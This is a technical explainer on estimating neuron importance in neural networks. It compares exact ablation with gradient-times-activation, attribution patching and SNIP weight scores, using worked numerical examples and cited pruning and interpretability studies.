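# Ranking Neurons by Importance with Gradient Times Activation, SNIP, Fisher Scores and Integrated Gradients

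## What deactivating a neuron changes, and what it costs to measure

A neuron's importance is how much a trained neural network's output depends on it. Researchers rank neurons by importance to find which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and engineers do it to decide which parts to prune, or remove. The direct method is to switch one neuron off, run the network again and record the change in output. This takes a separate run for every neuron, so researchers have developed several scores that need less computation, among them gradient times activation, SNIP, Fisher-style squared scores and integrated gradients. These four scores use derivatives, which a computer can calculate for all neurons together.

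A neural network is a chain of layers. A neuron, or unit, multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write the result as t = σ(b + Σ w_p t_p), where the t_p are the previous layer's outputs, the w_p the weights, b the bias and σ the nonlinear function. A common σ is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output is its activation, written a_i for neuron i, and it varies with the network's input.

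A convolutional network applies each of its small filters at every position of an image, and "neuron" here means a whole channel, the grid of values that one filter produces. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the neurons are in the MLP blocks, small feedforward networks that alternate with the attention layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the values inside the block, just before the matrix that produces its output, as the neurons. On a grammar task, the sets of neurons that account for the model's behaviour were about a hundred times smaller with this choice than with the values at the block's output.

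A forward pass computes the output from an input. Measuring a change in the output requires a single number, called the metric. It can be the loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer that training tries to reduce), the log-probability of the correct answer, or a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Arora and colleagues, for instance, subtract the logit of the verb form with the wrong grammatical number from the logit of the correct form. A backward pass starts at the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer, back toward the input, to compute the gradient, which is the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation and every weight. Each derivative is the change in the metric per unit of a very small change in that one activation or weight.

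### Gates and the exact effect

A convenient way to describe deactivation is to put a multiplier m_i, a gate, on each neuron's activation. With m_i = 1 the neuron works as usual, and with m_i = 0 the rest of the network receives zero from it. If L is the metric, the exact effect of neuron i is

L(m_i = 0) − L(m_i = 1),

with all other gates left at 1 and everything downstream of the neuron recomputed. When L is the loss, a positive effect means that the neuron was helping on that input, and a negative effect that the network would have done better without it.

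The definition dates from the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. The paper also expressed this difference using a coefficient that gates the unit's output. It explained why the size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor substitute for relevance. Large effects can cancel in later layers. The receiving units may be saturated, so that even a large input barely changes their output, or may have weak outgoing connections themselves. A unit whose activity hardly varies can be replaced by a bias. In one test, a network had four inputs, and the first alone was enough to get every answer right. The trained weights (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01) still followed each input's correlation with the answer, but the measured relevance was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the others.

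The examples from here on use a network small enough to check by hand. Three neurons, each with activation 1, feed a single logit z through output weights 3, 1.5 and −1.6, so z = 3 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 2.9. The correct answer is "yes", and the network gives it probability 1/(1 + e^−z), about 0.948. The loss is log(1 + e^−z), about 0.0536.

| Neuron | Output weight | Logit without it | Loss without it | Exact effect |
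|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.7444 | +0.6908 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2204 | +0.1669 |
| 3 | −1.6 | 4.5 | 0.0110 | −0.0425 |

Ranked by the size of the change in loss, the true order is 1, 2, 3. Neuron 3 has a slightly larger weight than neuron 2, but removing it changes the loss only a quarter as much. This is because the loss started at 0.0536 and cannot fall below zero, but it can rise much further. Rankings of neurons therefore depend on the metric. The logit z has no such lower limit, and removing neurons 1, 2 and 3 changes it by −3, −1.5 and +1.6 respectively, so the order becomes 1, 3, 2.

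In this example, the output is just a sum of the neurons' contributions. In a deep network, removing a neuron also changes the activations of later neurons, and the exact effect includes those changes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how language models judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they gave one neuron in layer 18 the value it takes on the opposite statement, and the model's margin for the correct verdict (summed over the true and the false version) fell from 7.78 to 3.67. In the intact model, a neuron in layer 23 contributed 0.10 against the correct verdict. As they weakened and then reversed the layer-18 neuron's signal, the layer-23 neuron's contribution shifted to favor the correct verdict, by up to 0.25. Earlier work had described such shifts as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that no repair mechanism switches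 on, because the later neurons always oppose the earlier one in fixed proportion, and this opposition disappears when its signal is removed. On either explanation, removing a neuron can change the output by less than the neuron contributed.

### Zero, mean or a contrasting input

A deactivated neuron can be set to a value other than zero. With a baseline b_i, the gated activation is b_i + m_i(a_i − b_i), which equals a_i when the gate m_i is 1 and b_i when it is 0. The usual alternatives to zero are the neuron's mean activation over a dataset and its activation on a contrasting input.

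Setting a neuron to a constant baseline b_i is equivalent to deleting it and adding its weight times b_i to the biases of the next layer. A baseline of zero therefore measures everything the neuron supplies, including its constant part, while a baseline of the mean measures only the effect of how this input differs from the average one. Suppose the three neurons of the example have mean activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Setting each to its mean gives effects of +0.0181, +0.1142 and −0.0291, and the ranking becomes 2, 3, 1. Neuron 1 drops to last place because it is nearly always on, so its activation on this input is typical even though the network depends on it heavily.

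Researchers don't agree on which constant is more neutral. The case against zero is simple, leaving aside *Optimal ablation*, which is discussed below.

*Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that zero can be a highly unusual value for an inner neuron, so setting the neuron to zero can itself send a strong signal, whereas the mean is the best general guess at a withheld value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also call zero an arbitrary value for the model. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that clamping a unit to its mean did more damage in their image classifiers than clamping it to zero, and they used zero throughout. This may be because those networks had ReLU neurons, which often output zero. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, though the mean was slightly less harmful in a few of their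 networks.

Activation patching narrows the measurement further by using a contrasting prompt. For example, while the model processes "The parents", the experimenter gives one neuron the activation it has on "The parent". The result excludes whatever the neuron does equally on both prompts and leaves only its part in telling singular from plural. Patching and setting to zero can also change the activation by different amounts, depending on the neuron. If a neuron's activation is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, the two interventions are the same. If the activations are 1 and 0.8, setting it to zero changes it five times as much as patching does.

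Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from replacing an activation. The replacement deletes information about the input, and it may also distort what the later layers compute, either by resembling some other input or by conflicting with what the remaining components carry. They call this second kind spoofing, and to reduce it they search for the constant that gives the lowest loss. They tested this on the small language model GPT-2, with a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. Since the best constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, they attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. The ranking under zero had a correlation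 of 0.590 with the ranking under contrasting inputs, while the ranking under the mean had a correlation of 0.825 with it. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so these figures may not apply to single neurons.

Coarser findings can hold across baselines. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) set the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for a task to their values on a contrasting input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind (language, formal, social or physical reasoning) and 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. Mean and zero baselines gave similar results. The following sections use a zero baseline unless stated otherwise.

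### One run per neuron, or one backward pass

Measuring the exact effect of deactivating each of N neurons takes N + 1 forward passes for one input, one with the network intact and one with each neuron deactivated. For p inputs, it takes p(N + 1) passes, and Mozer and Smolensky gave this amount of computation as their reason for seeking an approximation.

The measurement is still practical for moderately sized networks. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) made it for all 4,224 channels of VGG-16, an image classifier. They call the result the oracle and used it to judge scores that take less computation. Language models are far larger. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total. A single input would therefore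 need 458,753 forward passes, one for each neuron and one for the intact model. At a hundred passes a second, that would take about 76 minutes, and a thousand inputs would take 53 days. Deactivating a neuron doesn't affect earlier layers, so their activations can be stored and reused. This saves roughly half the work, but a thousand inputs would still take nearly four weeks.

These figures assume that the experimenter switches a neuron off for the entire text. A language model recomputes each neuron at every token (a word or piece of a word), and many studies count each neuron at each token as a separate unit. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion such units for the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

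A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, regardless of the number of neurons, and gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation. With zero as the baseline, one forward and one backward pass give the activation and derivative of each of the 458,752 neurons. Using a contrasting input as the baseline requires one more forward pass, to record the activations on the second prompt. But a derivative describes how the metric behaves only near the neuron's present activation, and deactivating the neuron may move its activation far from that value.

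### Signs, sizes and ranks

The exact effect of removing a neuron can be positive or negative, so neurons can be ranked by the signed change in loss or by its magnitude. If removing a neuron lowers the loss by 0.5, it comes last in the signed ranking, below neurons whose removal has no effect, but near the top in the magnitude ranking. Molchanov and colleagues tried both orders for pruning and were surprised to find that removing the channels with the smallest absolute effect first preserved more accuracy than removing those with the lowest signed effect first.

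Opposite effects can also cancel when averaged over inputs. A neuron with an effect of +0.5 on one input and −0.5 on another has a mean effect of zero, although it matters on both. Taking the absolute value before averaging gives 0.5. Kramár and colleagues do this in their estimates to avoid cancellation.

A score can also rank neurons perfectly while estimating their effects badly. For example, a score that doubled every exact effect would still give the right ranking. The usual test of a ranking is Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(N(N² − 1)), where N is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's rank by the score and its true rank. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the three-neuron example, a score that swaps neurons 2 and 3 has a correlation of 0.5.

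Picking out the few most important units is easier than ranking all of them. In *FlyHack*, for example, Dhawan (2026) took a model of the fruit fly's visual system, replaced the signal of each of 604 classes of connection with its mean on other stimuli, and compared the measured effects with gradient-based estimates. Estimates built for that mean baseline had a Spearman correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects. Estimates built for a zero baseline had a correlation of only 0.126, yet their top 20 still included about 10 of the 20 most influential classes, compared with 13 for the matched estimates. The gap in correlation was nearly as wide (0.783 against 0.132) among the classes with the largest effects, so noise among classes with almost no effect does not explain it.

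## Gradient times activation as a first-order estimate

Gradient times activation is the simplest way to use a derivative to estimate how much the metric would change if a neuron were deactivated. It assumes that the metric keeps changing at its present rate as the neuron's activation goes from its current value to zero, so the estimated change is that rate multiplied by the distance.

The gate m_i makes the derivation short. Treat the metric L as a function of m_i alone, with all other gates at 1. A Taylor expansion gives a function's value at one point from its value and derivatives at another. Expanding around m_i = 1, where the neuron is on, and moving to m_i = 0 gives

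L(m_i = 0) = L(m_i = 1) − ∂L/∂m_i + ½ ∂²L/∂m_i² − …,

where all the derivatives are those at m_i = 1. The first-order estimate keeps the first derivative and drops the curvature and everything after it.

The derivative with respect to the gate follows from the chain rule. The rest of the network receives the value m_i·a_i, so raising the gate by a small amount δ raises that value by a_i·δ, and the metric changes by a_i·δ·∂L/∂a_i. Therefore

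∂L/∂m_i = a_i · ∂L/∂a_i, and

L(m_i = 0) − L(m_i = 1) ≈ −a_i · ∂L/∂a_i.

The estimate has a minus sign because removing a neuron lowers its gate. If the neuron's activation is positive and the loss falls as the activation rises, the product of gradient and activation is negative, so the estimated change in loss from removal is positive. The backward pass runs through all the later layers, so the estimate includes their response to the removal, but only to first order.

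In the three-neuron network, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p per unit of logit, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Here p is 0.948, so the rate is 0.0522. Each activation is 1, so the estimated effect on the loss of removing a neuron is its output weight times 0.0522.

| Neuron | Estimated effect | Exact effect | Estimate ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1565 | +0.6908 | 0.23 |
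| 2 | +0.0782 | +0.1669 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −0.0834 | −0.0425 | 1.96 |

The estimates get all three signs and the signed order right. By magnitude, however, neurons 2 and 3 swap places, and the estimate for neuron 1 is less than a quarter of the true effect. They swap because each estimate is the neuron's contribution to the logit times the same rate, 0.0522, so the estimates must rank the neurons as the logit does (1, 3, 2). But the true rate rises tenfold, to 0.525, as neuron 1 switches off and p falls from 0.948 to 0.475.

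The same factor appears in language models. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the gradient of the usual training loss and finds that its dominant term is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. When p is close to 1, the estimates for all the model's neurons are therefore small, even if removing one of them would make the answer wrong. If the metric is the logit itself, the estimates in the three-neuron network are exactly right, because the logit is a sum of the neurons' contributions.

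### Other baselines

For a baseline b_i other than zero, the gated activation is b_i + m_i(a_i − b_i). Its derivative with respect to the gate is a_i − b_i instead of a_i, and the estimated effect becomes

(b_i − a_i) · ∂L/∂a_i.

If b_i is the activation a′ on a contrasting input, the estimate is (a′ − a)·∂L/∂a, which is the formula for attribution patching. Baselines of zero and the mean activation are special cases of the same expression, and a single backward pass is enough for all of them.

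With the mean activations from the earlier example (0.9, 0.2 and 0.5), the estimates are +0.0156, +0.0626 and −0.0417, compared with exact effects of +0.0181, +0.1142 and −0.0291. The ranking by magnitude is now correct. Neuron 1's activation changes only from 1 to 0.9, so the constant rate is a fair approximation.

### Why the activation belongs in the score

The gradient alone doesn't reflect how much activation is removed when a neuron is deactivated. If one neuron has a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0.01, and another has a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 4, the first neuron's gradient is ten times larger. But the estimated effects of removing them are −0.05 and −2, so the second neuron's effect is forty times larger. With a zero baseline, a neuron whose activation is already zero scores zero whatever its gradient, which is exactly right because setting it to zero changes nothing.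 With a contrasting input as the baseline, the same neuron can have a large score.

The product also removes an arbitrary choice of units. Multiply the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron by a positive number s, and its activation becomes s·a_i. Divide its outgoing weights by s, and the next layer receives the same values as before. The network computes the same function, and removing the neuron has the same effect. The gradient with respect to the new activation is 1/s times the old one, so the product is

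(s·a_i) · (1/s · ∂L/∂a_i) = a_i · ∂L/∂a_i.

With s = 10, neuron 2 of the example would have an activation of 10 and an output weight of 0.15. It would move to the top of a ranking by activation and to the bottom of a ranking by gradient, but its gradient times activation would stay at −0.0782. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) makes this argument about another common score, the variance of a neuron's activation. Rescaling multiplies the variance by s², so choosing s separately for each neuron can put neurons of nonzero variance in any order without changing the network's behavior. The paper's remedy multiplies the variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights, so s cancels as it does in gradient times activation.

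### Adding scores over tokens, positions and neurons

Switching a neuron off at every token of a text, or a channel at every position of an image, means using one gate for all its values. The derivative with respect to a shared gate is the sum of the separate products,

∂L/∂m_i = Σ_t a_{i,t} · ∂L/∂a_{i,t},

where t runs over the tokens or positions. The terms keep their signs. If removing the neuron at one token would raise the loss by an estimated 0.3, and removing it at another would lower the loss by 0.2, the estimate for removing it at both is a rise of 0.1. Taking absolute values first would give 0.5, which measures how active the neuron's role is across the text but doesn't estimate the effect of any single deactivation.

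Molchanov and colleagues also combine all positions of an image channel before taking the absolute value, but they average instead of summing. Averaging doesn't change the ranking within a layer, where all channels have the same number of positions, but it does change the ranking between layers, because the maps shrink with depth. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) scores the attention heads of a 66-billion-parameter language model and sums the products over the whole token sequence before taking the absolute value.

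The scores of neurons in the same layer also add up to the first-order estimate for removing them together. For the three neurons in the example, the scores sum to +0.1513, but removing all three raises the loss by 0.6395. The exact effects of removing each neuron alone don't add up to the joint effect either, since they sum to 0.8152. Scores from different layers don't add up to the first-order estimate for joint removal. If an early neuron acts only through one later neuron and everything is linear, removing either one removes the same contribution, so the sum of their scores counts it twice.

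### From skeletonization to attribution patching

Researchers have derived this score several times, usually for a different kind of component. Mozer and Smolensky derived it in 1989 from a gate on each unit's output, which they called the unit's attentional strength. They took the derivative of the error with respect to the gate at a value of 1 and assumed that it stayed constant down to 0. Because the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, they smoothed it by adding 20% of each new value to 80% of the running estimate.

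Mozer and Smolensky also ran into the problem of the shrinking rate. One of their networks had to switch its output on when inputs A and B were both on or, as an exception, when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounted for 15 of the 16 input patterns, but with the usual squared error its estimated relevance was 0.029, slightly below the exception unit's 0.033. The derivative of a squared error is proportional to the remaining error, and the network learned the exception last, so the exception pattern dominated the estimate. They switched to the absolute error for measuring relevance, while still training on the squared error, and the estimates became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

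In another test, a network learned to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, although two were enough. Repeatedly removing the input with the lowest estimated importance left two features that were enough for the task in all 100 runs, while random removal would have done so 9.5% of the time.

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues derived the score again for the channels of image classifiers by expanding the loss in the activation itself. They compared it with *Optimal Brain Damage*, a pruning method published in 1990 by LeCun and colleagues, who dropped the first-order term and kept the second-order one, reasoning that training ends where the average gradient is close to zero. The same argument applies to gates, since a neuron's gate has the same effect as scaling its outgoing weights, which training has already adjusted. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the product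 y = a_i·∂L/∂a_i averages to zero over the training data but still varies from example to example. If y is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the average of |y| is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The first-order term is therefore still informative if one takes absolute values before averaging over examples.

They then tested both methods against the measured effect of removing each channel. The table gives Spearman correlations between the scores and the absolute change in loss, with channels from all layers pooled. "Normalized" means that they divided each score by the L2 norm of its layer's scores.

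| Network and dataset | Gradient × activation, raw | Gradient × activation, normalized | Mean activation, normalized | Optimal Brain Damage, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

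Gradient times activation did best on the four smaller tasks, but only after normalization. On ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, Optimal Brain Damage did better, and so did the plain size of a channel's weights (0.67). The need for normalization suggests that the raw scores are inaccurate, because exact effects can be compared between layers without it, and accurate estimates could be too. The raw scores ranked channels in the first layers too high. Averaging over positions can't be the reason, because the first layers have the largest maps, so their scores are divided by the largest numbers. Even within single layers of VGG-16 on the bird images, the correlation ranged from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth.

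The main practical advantage of gradient times activation was speed. Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to score the channels in the researchers' implementation, although they say a better one could reduce the difference to 50%. Pruning with gradient times activation cut a hand-gesture recognizer's computation 12.6-fold and left its accuracy 2.5 percentage points lower after retraining. Such results are weaker evidence about the ranking than the correlations are, because retraining repairs much of the damage from removing the wrong channels. When the researchers pruned AlexNet on ImageNet and compared networks that required equal computation, the score beat random removal by at most 4 points.

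Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the score to attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens in a transformer. They put a mask variable on each head and took the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to it. By the chain rule, this is the absolute value of the dot product of the head's output and its gradient, which they note is equivalent to the score of Molchanov and colleagues. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could prune 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT, a language model, without a noticeable drop in performance.

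This order also worked better than one based on removing each head and measuring the result, even though the gradient score is an approximation. The measured order used the change in translation quality or accuracy, which are coarse metrics, while the gradient score used the loss, which reflects small changes on every example. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 changed the quality score significantly when removed alone, and half of those improved it. The order of the other 88 was probably mostly noise.

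Later papers use this method for other purposes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Neuron-level Plasticity Control* (Paik, Oh and colleagues, 2019) uses it to find neurons that a network should preserve while it learns a new task, and lowers the learning rates of those with high scores. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines it with a measure of how widely each attention head spreads its attention. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies it to the attention heads of image generators, with the same normalization by layer.

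Attribution patching was developed in interpretability research to approximate activation patching. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) describes a project begun at Anthropic with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Nanda knew of other gradient-based attribution methods, but none that focused on approximating the small changes made by patching. The experimenter does the backward pass on the prompt whose run they want to alter. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated that the method would be 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every token. Nanda intended it for picking out candidates to check with activation patching. For that purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one. Kramár and colleagues later found conditions under which the method does miss important components.

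Nanda also proposed a version without a second prompt that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. This is gradient times activation with a zero baseline. A reader of *Attribution Patching* objected in the comments that an estimate of the effect of setting the weight to zero needs a minus sign. Nanda agreed, but preferred positive numbers to mean "important". Both conventions are in use, so interpreting the sign of a published score requires checking its definition.

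Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, stated the method as a first-order Taylor expansion and applied it to the connections between components. They also noted that it fails completely for KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure damage. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero for the intact model and can't be negative, so the intact model is at its minimum, where every derivative is zero. All the estimates are then zero, however much damage a real removal would do.

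### The objection to activation and gradient times activation

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, object to both the activation and its product with the gradient as measures of importance. They object to the activation alone because a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so it can't show whether the neuron raises or lowers the output. In the three-neuron network, all the activations are 1, so the score doesn't separate the neurons.

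Two small examples have been given against gradient times activation, though both need a slight correction to work as intended. In one, a neuron has activation y = 2 and the output is min(y, 1), which is 1. A small change in y doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the score are zero, yet setting y to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the other, y is 1.1 and the output is max(y − 1, 0), which is 0.1. The gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the drop in output from removing the neuron. Neurons 1 and 3 of the running example show milder forms of the same two errors.

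Dhamdhere and colleagues instead propose conductance, which sums gradients along a path of inputs from a baseline to the actual input. They compared the scores with the measured drop in the top label's logit after removing filters (channels) from an image classifier, and did the same for a text sentiment classifier. The Pearson correlations, which compare sizes rather than ranks, were higher for the score they had criticized.

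| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The paper calls this advantage an artifact, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient in one large step. But if a neuron's importance means the effect of deactivating it, the effect of that large step is what the score should estimate. The choice of metric is a better reason for caution, because a logit avoids the shrinking 1 − p factor that makes the estimates for the loss inaccurate. Also, the image test evaluated each score only on the ten filters per image that it ranked highest, so the three correlations don't cover the same filters.

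Conductance did better than gradient times activation at selecting filters for a new classifier. With five filters, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over four sets of labels, was 68.9% with conductance and 56.9% with gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the gap narrowed to 87.8% against 84.4%. A filter can do well on this test if its activations distinguish one class from another, even if the original network's output hardly depends on it.

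## SNIP weight scores and their sum over a neuron

SNIP scores individual weights instead of neurons, but it starts from the same gate. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, put a gate c_j on every weight w_j, so that the network uses the value c_j·w_j, and consider how much the loss L changes when one gate goes from 1 to 0. To avoid a separate forward pass for each weight, they use the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate at c = 1. By the chain rule,

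∂L/∂c_j = w_j · ∂L/∂w_j.

The derivative ∂L/∂w_j measures the effect on the loss of adding a small amount to the weight. Multiplying it by w_j gives the effect of changing the weight by a small percentage, so the product can approximate the effect of removing the weight.

Lee and colleagues take the absolute value of this product and divide it by the total over all weights:

s_j = |w_j · ∂L/∂w_j| / Σ_k |w_k · ∂L/∂w_k|.

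The division makes the scores add up to 1 but doesn't change their order. SNIP then keeps the κ weights with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

In the three-neuron network, the saliencies of the output weights equal the absolute values of the neurons' gradient times activation. After normalization they are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.26. With κ = 2, SNIP removes neuron 2's weight, although removing neuron 3's would lower the loss.

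### Pruning before training

Lee and colleagues designed SNIP to prune a network before training it. Most earlier methods trained a large network first, then alternated between removing weights and retraining. SNIP scores the random starting weights on one batch of about a hundred examples and prunes once. The smaller network then trains as usual.

This purpose explains the absolute value. Skeletonization kept the sign, so it first pruned the units whose removal would raise the loss least or even lower it. In an untrained network, a weight that currently raises the loss can still be useful, because training can shrink it or reverse its sign. Lee and colleagues reason that a large derivative of either sign shows that the loss is sensitive to the connection, so the connection should stay and its weight should be learned. They also object that a signed score depends on the loss before pruning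 and therefore needs a trained network.

These reasons matter less when the network is already trained and its weights will stay as they are, because a harmful weight is then a good one to remove. Even so, Molchanov and colleagues got better results with absolute values when they pruned trained image classifiers.

SNIP's scores also depend on how the random starting weights are chosen. Lee and colleagues recommend variance scaling, which sets the spread of each layer's weights so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. They removed 90% of the weights from a GRU, a network that reads its input in sequence, and trained it to recognize handwritten digits. Its error was 1.8% with variance scaling and about 47% without it.

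On the same digits, a small fully connected network had an error of 1.7% unpruned, 1.6% with 95% of its weights removed and 2.4% with 98% removed. A version of VGG kept 449,000 of its 15 million weights, and its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 8.26% to 8.00%. These results show that a heavily pruned network can still learn the task, but they are again weak evidence about the ranking because the networks were trained after pruning.

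### Adding up a neuron's weights

A neuron's outgoing weights connect it to the next layer. Before applying its nonlinearity, unit k of that layer computes z_k = Σ_i w_ki·a_i + b_k. Raising w_ki by a small amount δ raises z_k by a_i·δ, so ∂L/∂w_ki = a_i·∂L/∂z_k. Multiplying by the weight and adding over all the units k gives

Σ_k w_ki · ∂L/∂w_ki = a_i · Σ_k w_ki · ∂L/∂z_k = a_i · ∂L/∂a_i.

The signed saliencies of a neuron's outgoing weights therefore sum exactly to its gradient times activation, whatever its nonlinearity. This is expected, since setting all the outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting the activation to zero.

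The last step of the derivation assumes that the neuron affects the loss only through these weights. This is true in a transformer's MLP block, where only the output matrix takes the neurons' activations as input. If a skip connection also adds the activation directly to a later layer, the weights account for only part of the derivative. A language model uses the same weights at every token, so each weight's gradient includes contributions from all the tokens. The sum of the scores therefore estimates the effect on the loss of switching the neuron off throughout the text.

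The incoming weights need more care. With z_i = Σ_j w_ij·x_j + b_i as the neuron's own sum over its inputs x_j, the same steps give

Σ_j w_ij · ∂L/∂w_ij + b_i · ∂L/∂b_i = z_i · ∂L/∂z_i = z_i · σ′(z_i) · ∂L/∂a_i.

The sum of weight times gradient over a neuron's incoming weights and bias equals a_i·∂L/∂a_i only if z·σ′(z) = σ(z). For a ReLU, both sides are z when z is positive and zero when it is negative. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues, 2020) proves that the incoming and outgoing sums agree for ReLU, leaky ReLU and linear units. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of such a unit by 0.99 multiplies its activation by 0.99, just as a gate of 0.99 would.

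Many language models use GELU, a smoothed ReLU. It is defined as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Differentiating gives

z·σ′(z) = z·Φ(z) + z²·φ(z),

where φ is the normal density. The extra term z²·φ(z) is small when z is far from zero. If ∂L/∂a_i = 1, the incoming sum at z = 3 is 3.04 and the outgoing sum is 3.00. At z = 1 they are 1.08 and 0.84, and at z = −1 they are +0.08 and −0.16, so they even disagree about the sign.

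A gated unit, the type used in Llama 3, computes a = g(u)·v, where u and v are separate weighted sums of its input. The activation a is proportional to v, so the saliencies of v's weights sum exactly to gradient times activation. Adding the saliencies of u's weights counts the neuron roughly twice. For the usual choice g(u) = u/(1 + e^−u), the total is 2.27 times the correct value at u = 1 and 1.27 times at u = −1. Because this factor varies with u, it can change the ranking.

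Batch normalization makes the sum of signed saliencies over a neuron's incoming weights useless for scoring the neuron. It normalizes the neuron's pre-activation by the mean and standard deviation over the batch, so doubling all the incoming weights changes nothing downstream. As Tanaka and colleagues point out, the signed saliencies of those weights then add up to zero, even if the network depends heavily on the neuron, so the outgoing weights are the better choice for scoring neurons.

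### What the absolute value does

SNIP takes the absolute value of each weight's saliency, so adding up SNIP scores over a neuron gives a different result from adding up the signed saliencies. Suppose a neuron has two outgoing weights with saliencies of +1.0 and −0.9. Their signed sum is 0.1, but their SNIP sum is 1.9. Another neuron has one outgoing weight with a saliency of 0.5. The SNIP sum ranks the first neuron far above the second, although the estimated effect of removing the first is a fifth as large.

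The same problem appears if we rewrite the three-neuron network without changing what it computes. For example, we can insert two linear units between the neurons and the logit, each with an output weight of 1. Neuron 2 now feeds one unit with a weight of 4 and the other with a weight of −2.5, so it still adds 1.5 to the logit. Neurons 1 and 3 keep their single weights of 3 and −1.6.

| Neuron | Outgoing weights | First-order estimate | SNIP sum | Exact effect |
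|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.1565 | 0.1565 | +0.6908 |
| 2 | 4 and −2.5 | +0.0782 | 0.3390 | +0.1669 |
| 3 | −1.6 | −0.0834 | 0.0834 | −0.0425 |

Neuron 2 moves to the top of the SNIP ranking, even though removing it has the same effect as before. Weights of 40 and −38.5 would raise its SNIP sum about twelvefold, again without changing the effect of removing it.

A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum. A neuron with a low SNIP sum therefore always has a small first-order estimate, but a high SNIP sum may come only from large contributions that cancel. Ignoring this cancellation makes sense when pruning single weights. If one weight contributes +1.0 and another −0.9, removing only the second leaves nothing to offset the +1.0. But removing the neuron removes both weights at once, so it is a mistake to treat the SNIP sum as the effect of that removal.

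### SNIP for kernels and whole neurons

Applying the gate directly to a neuron avoids cancellation between its weights, because the derivative combines them before the absolute value is taken. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, compared the two approaches on image classifiers. They wanted to find the parts of a network that compute one chosen channel, so they used that channel's activation as the metric instead of the loss. They scored kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one channel to another.

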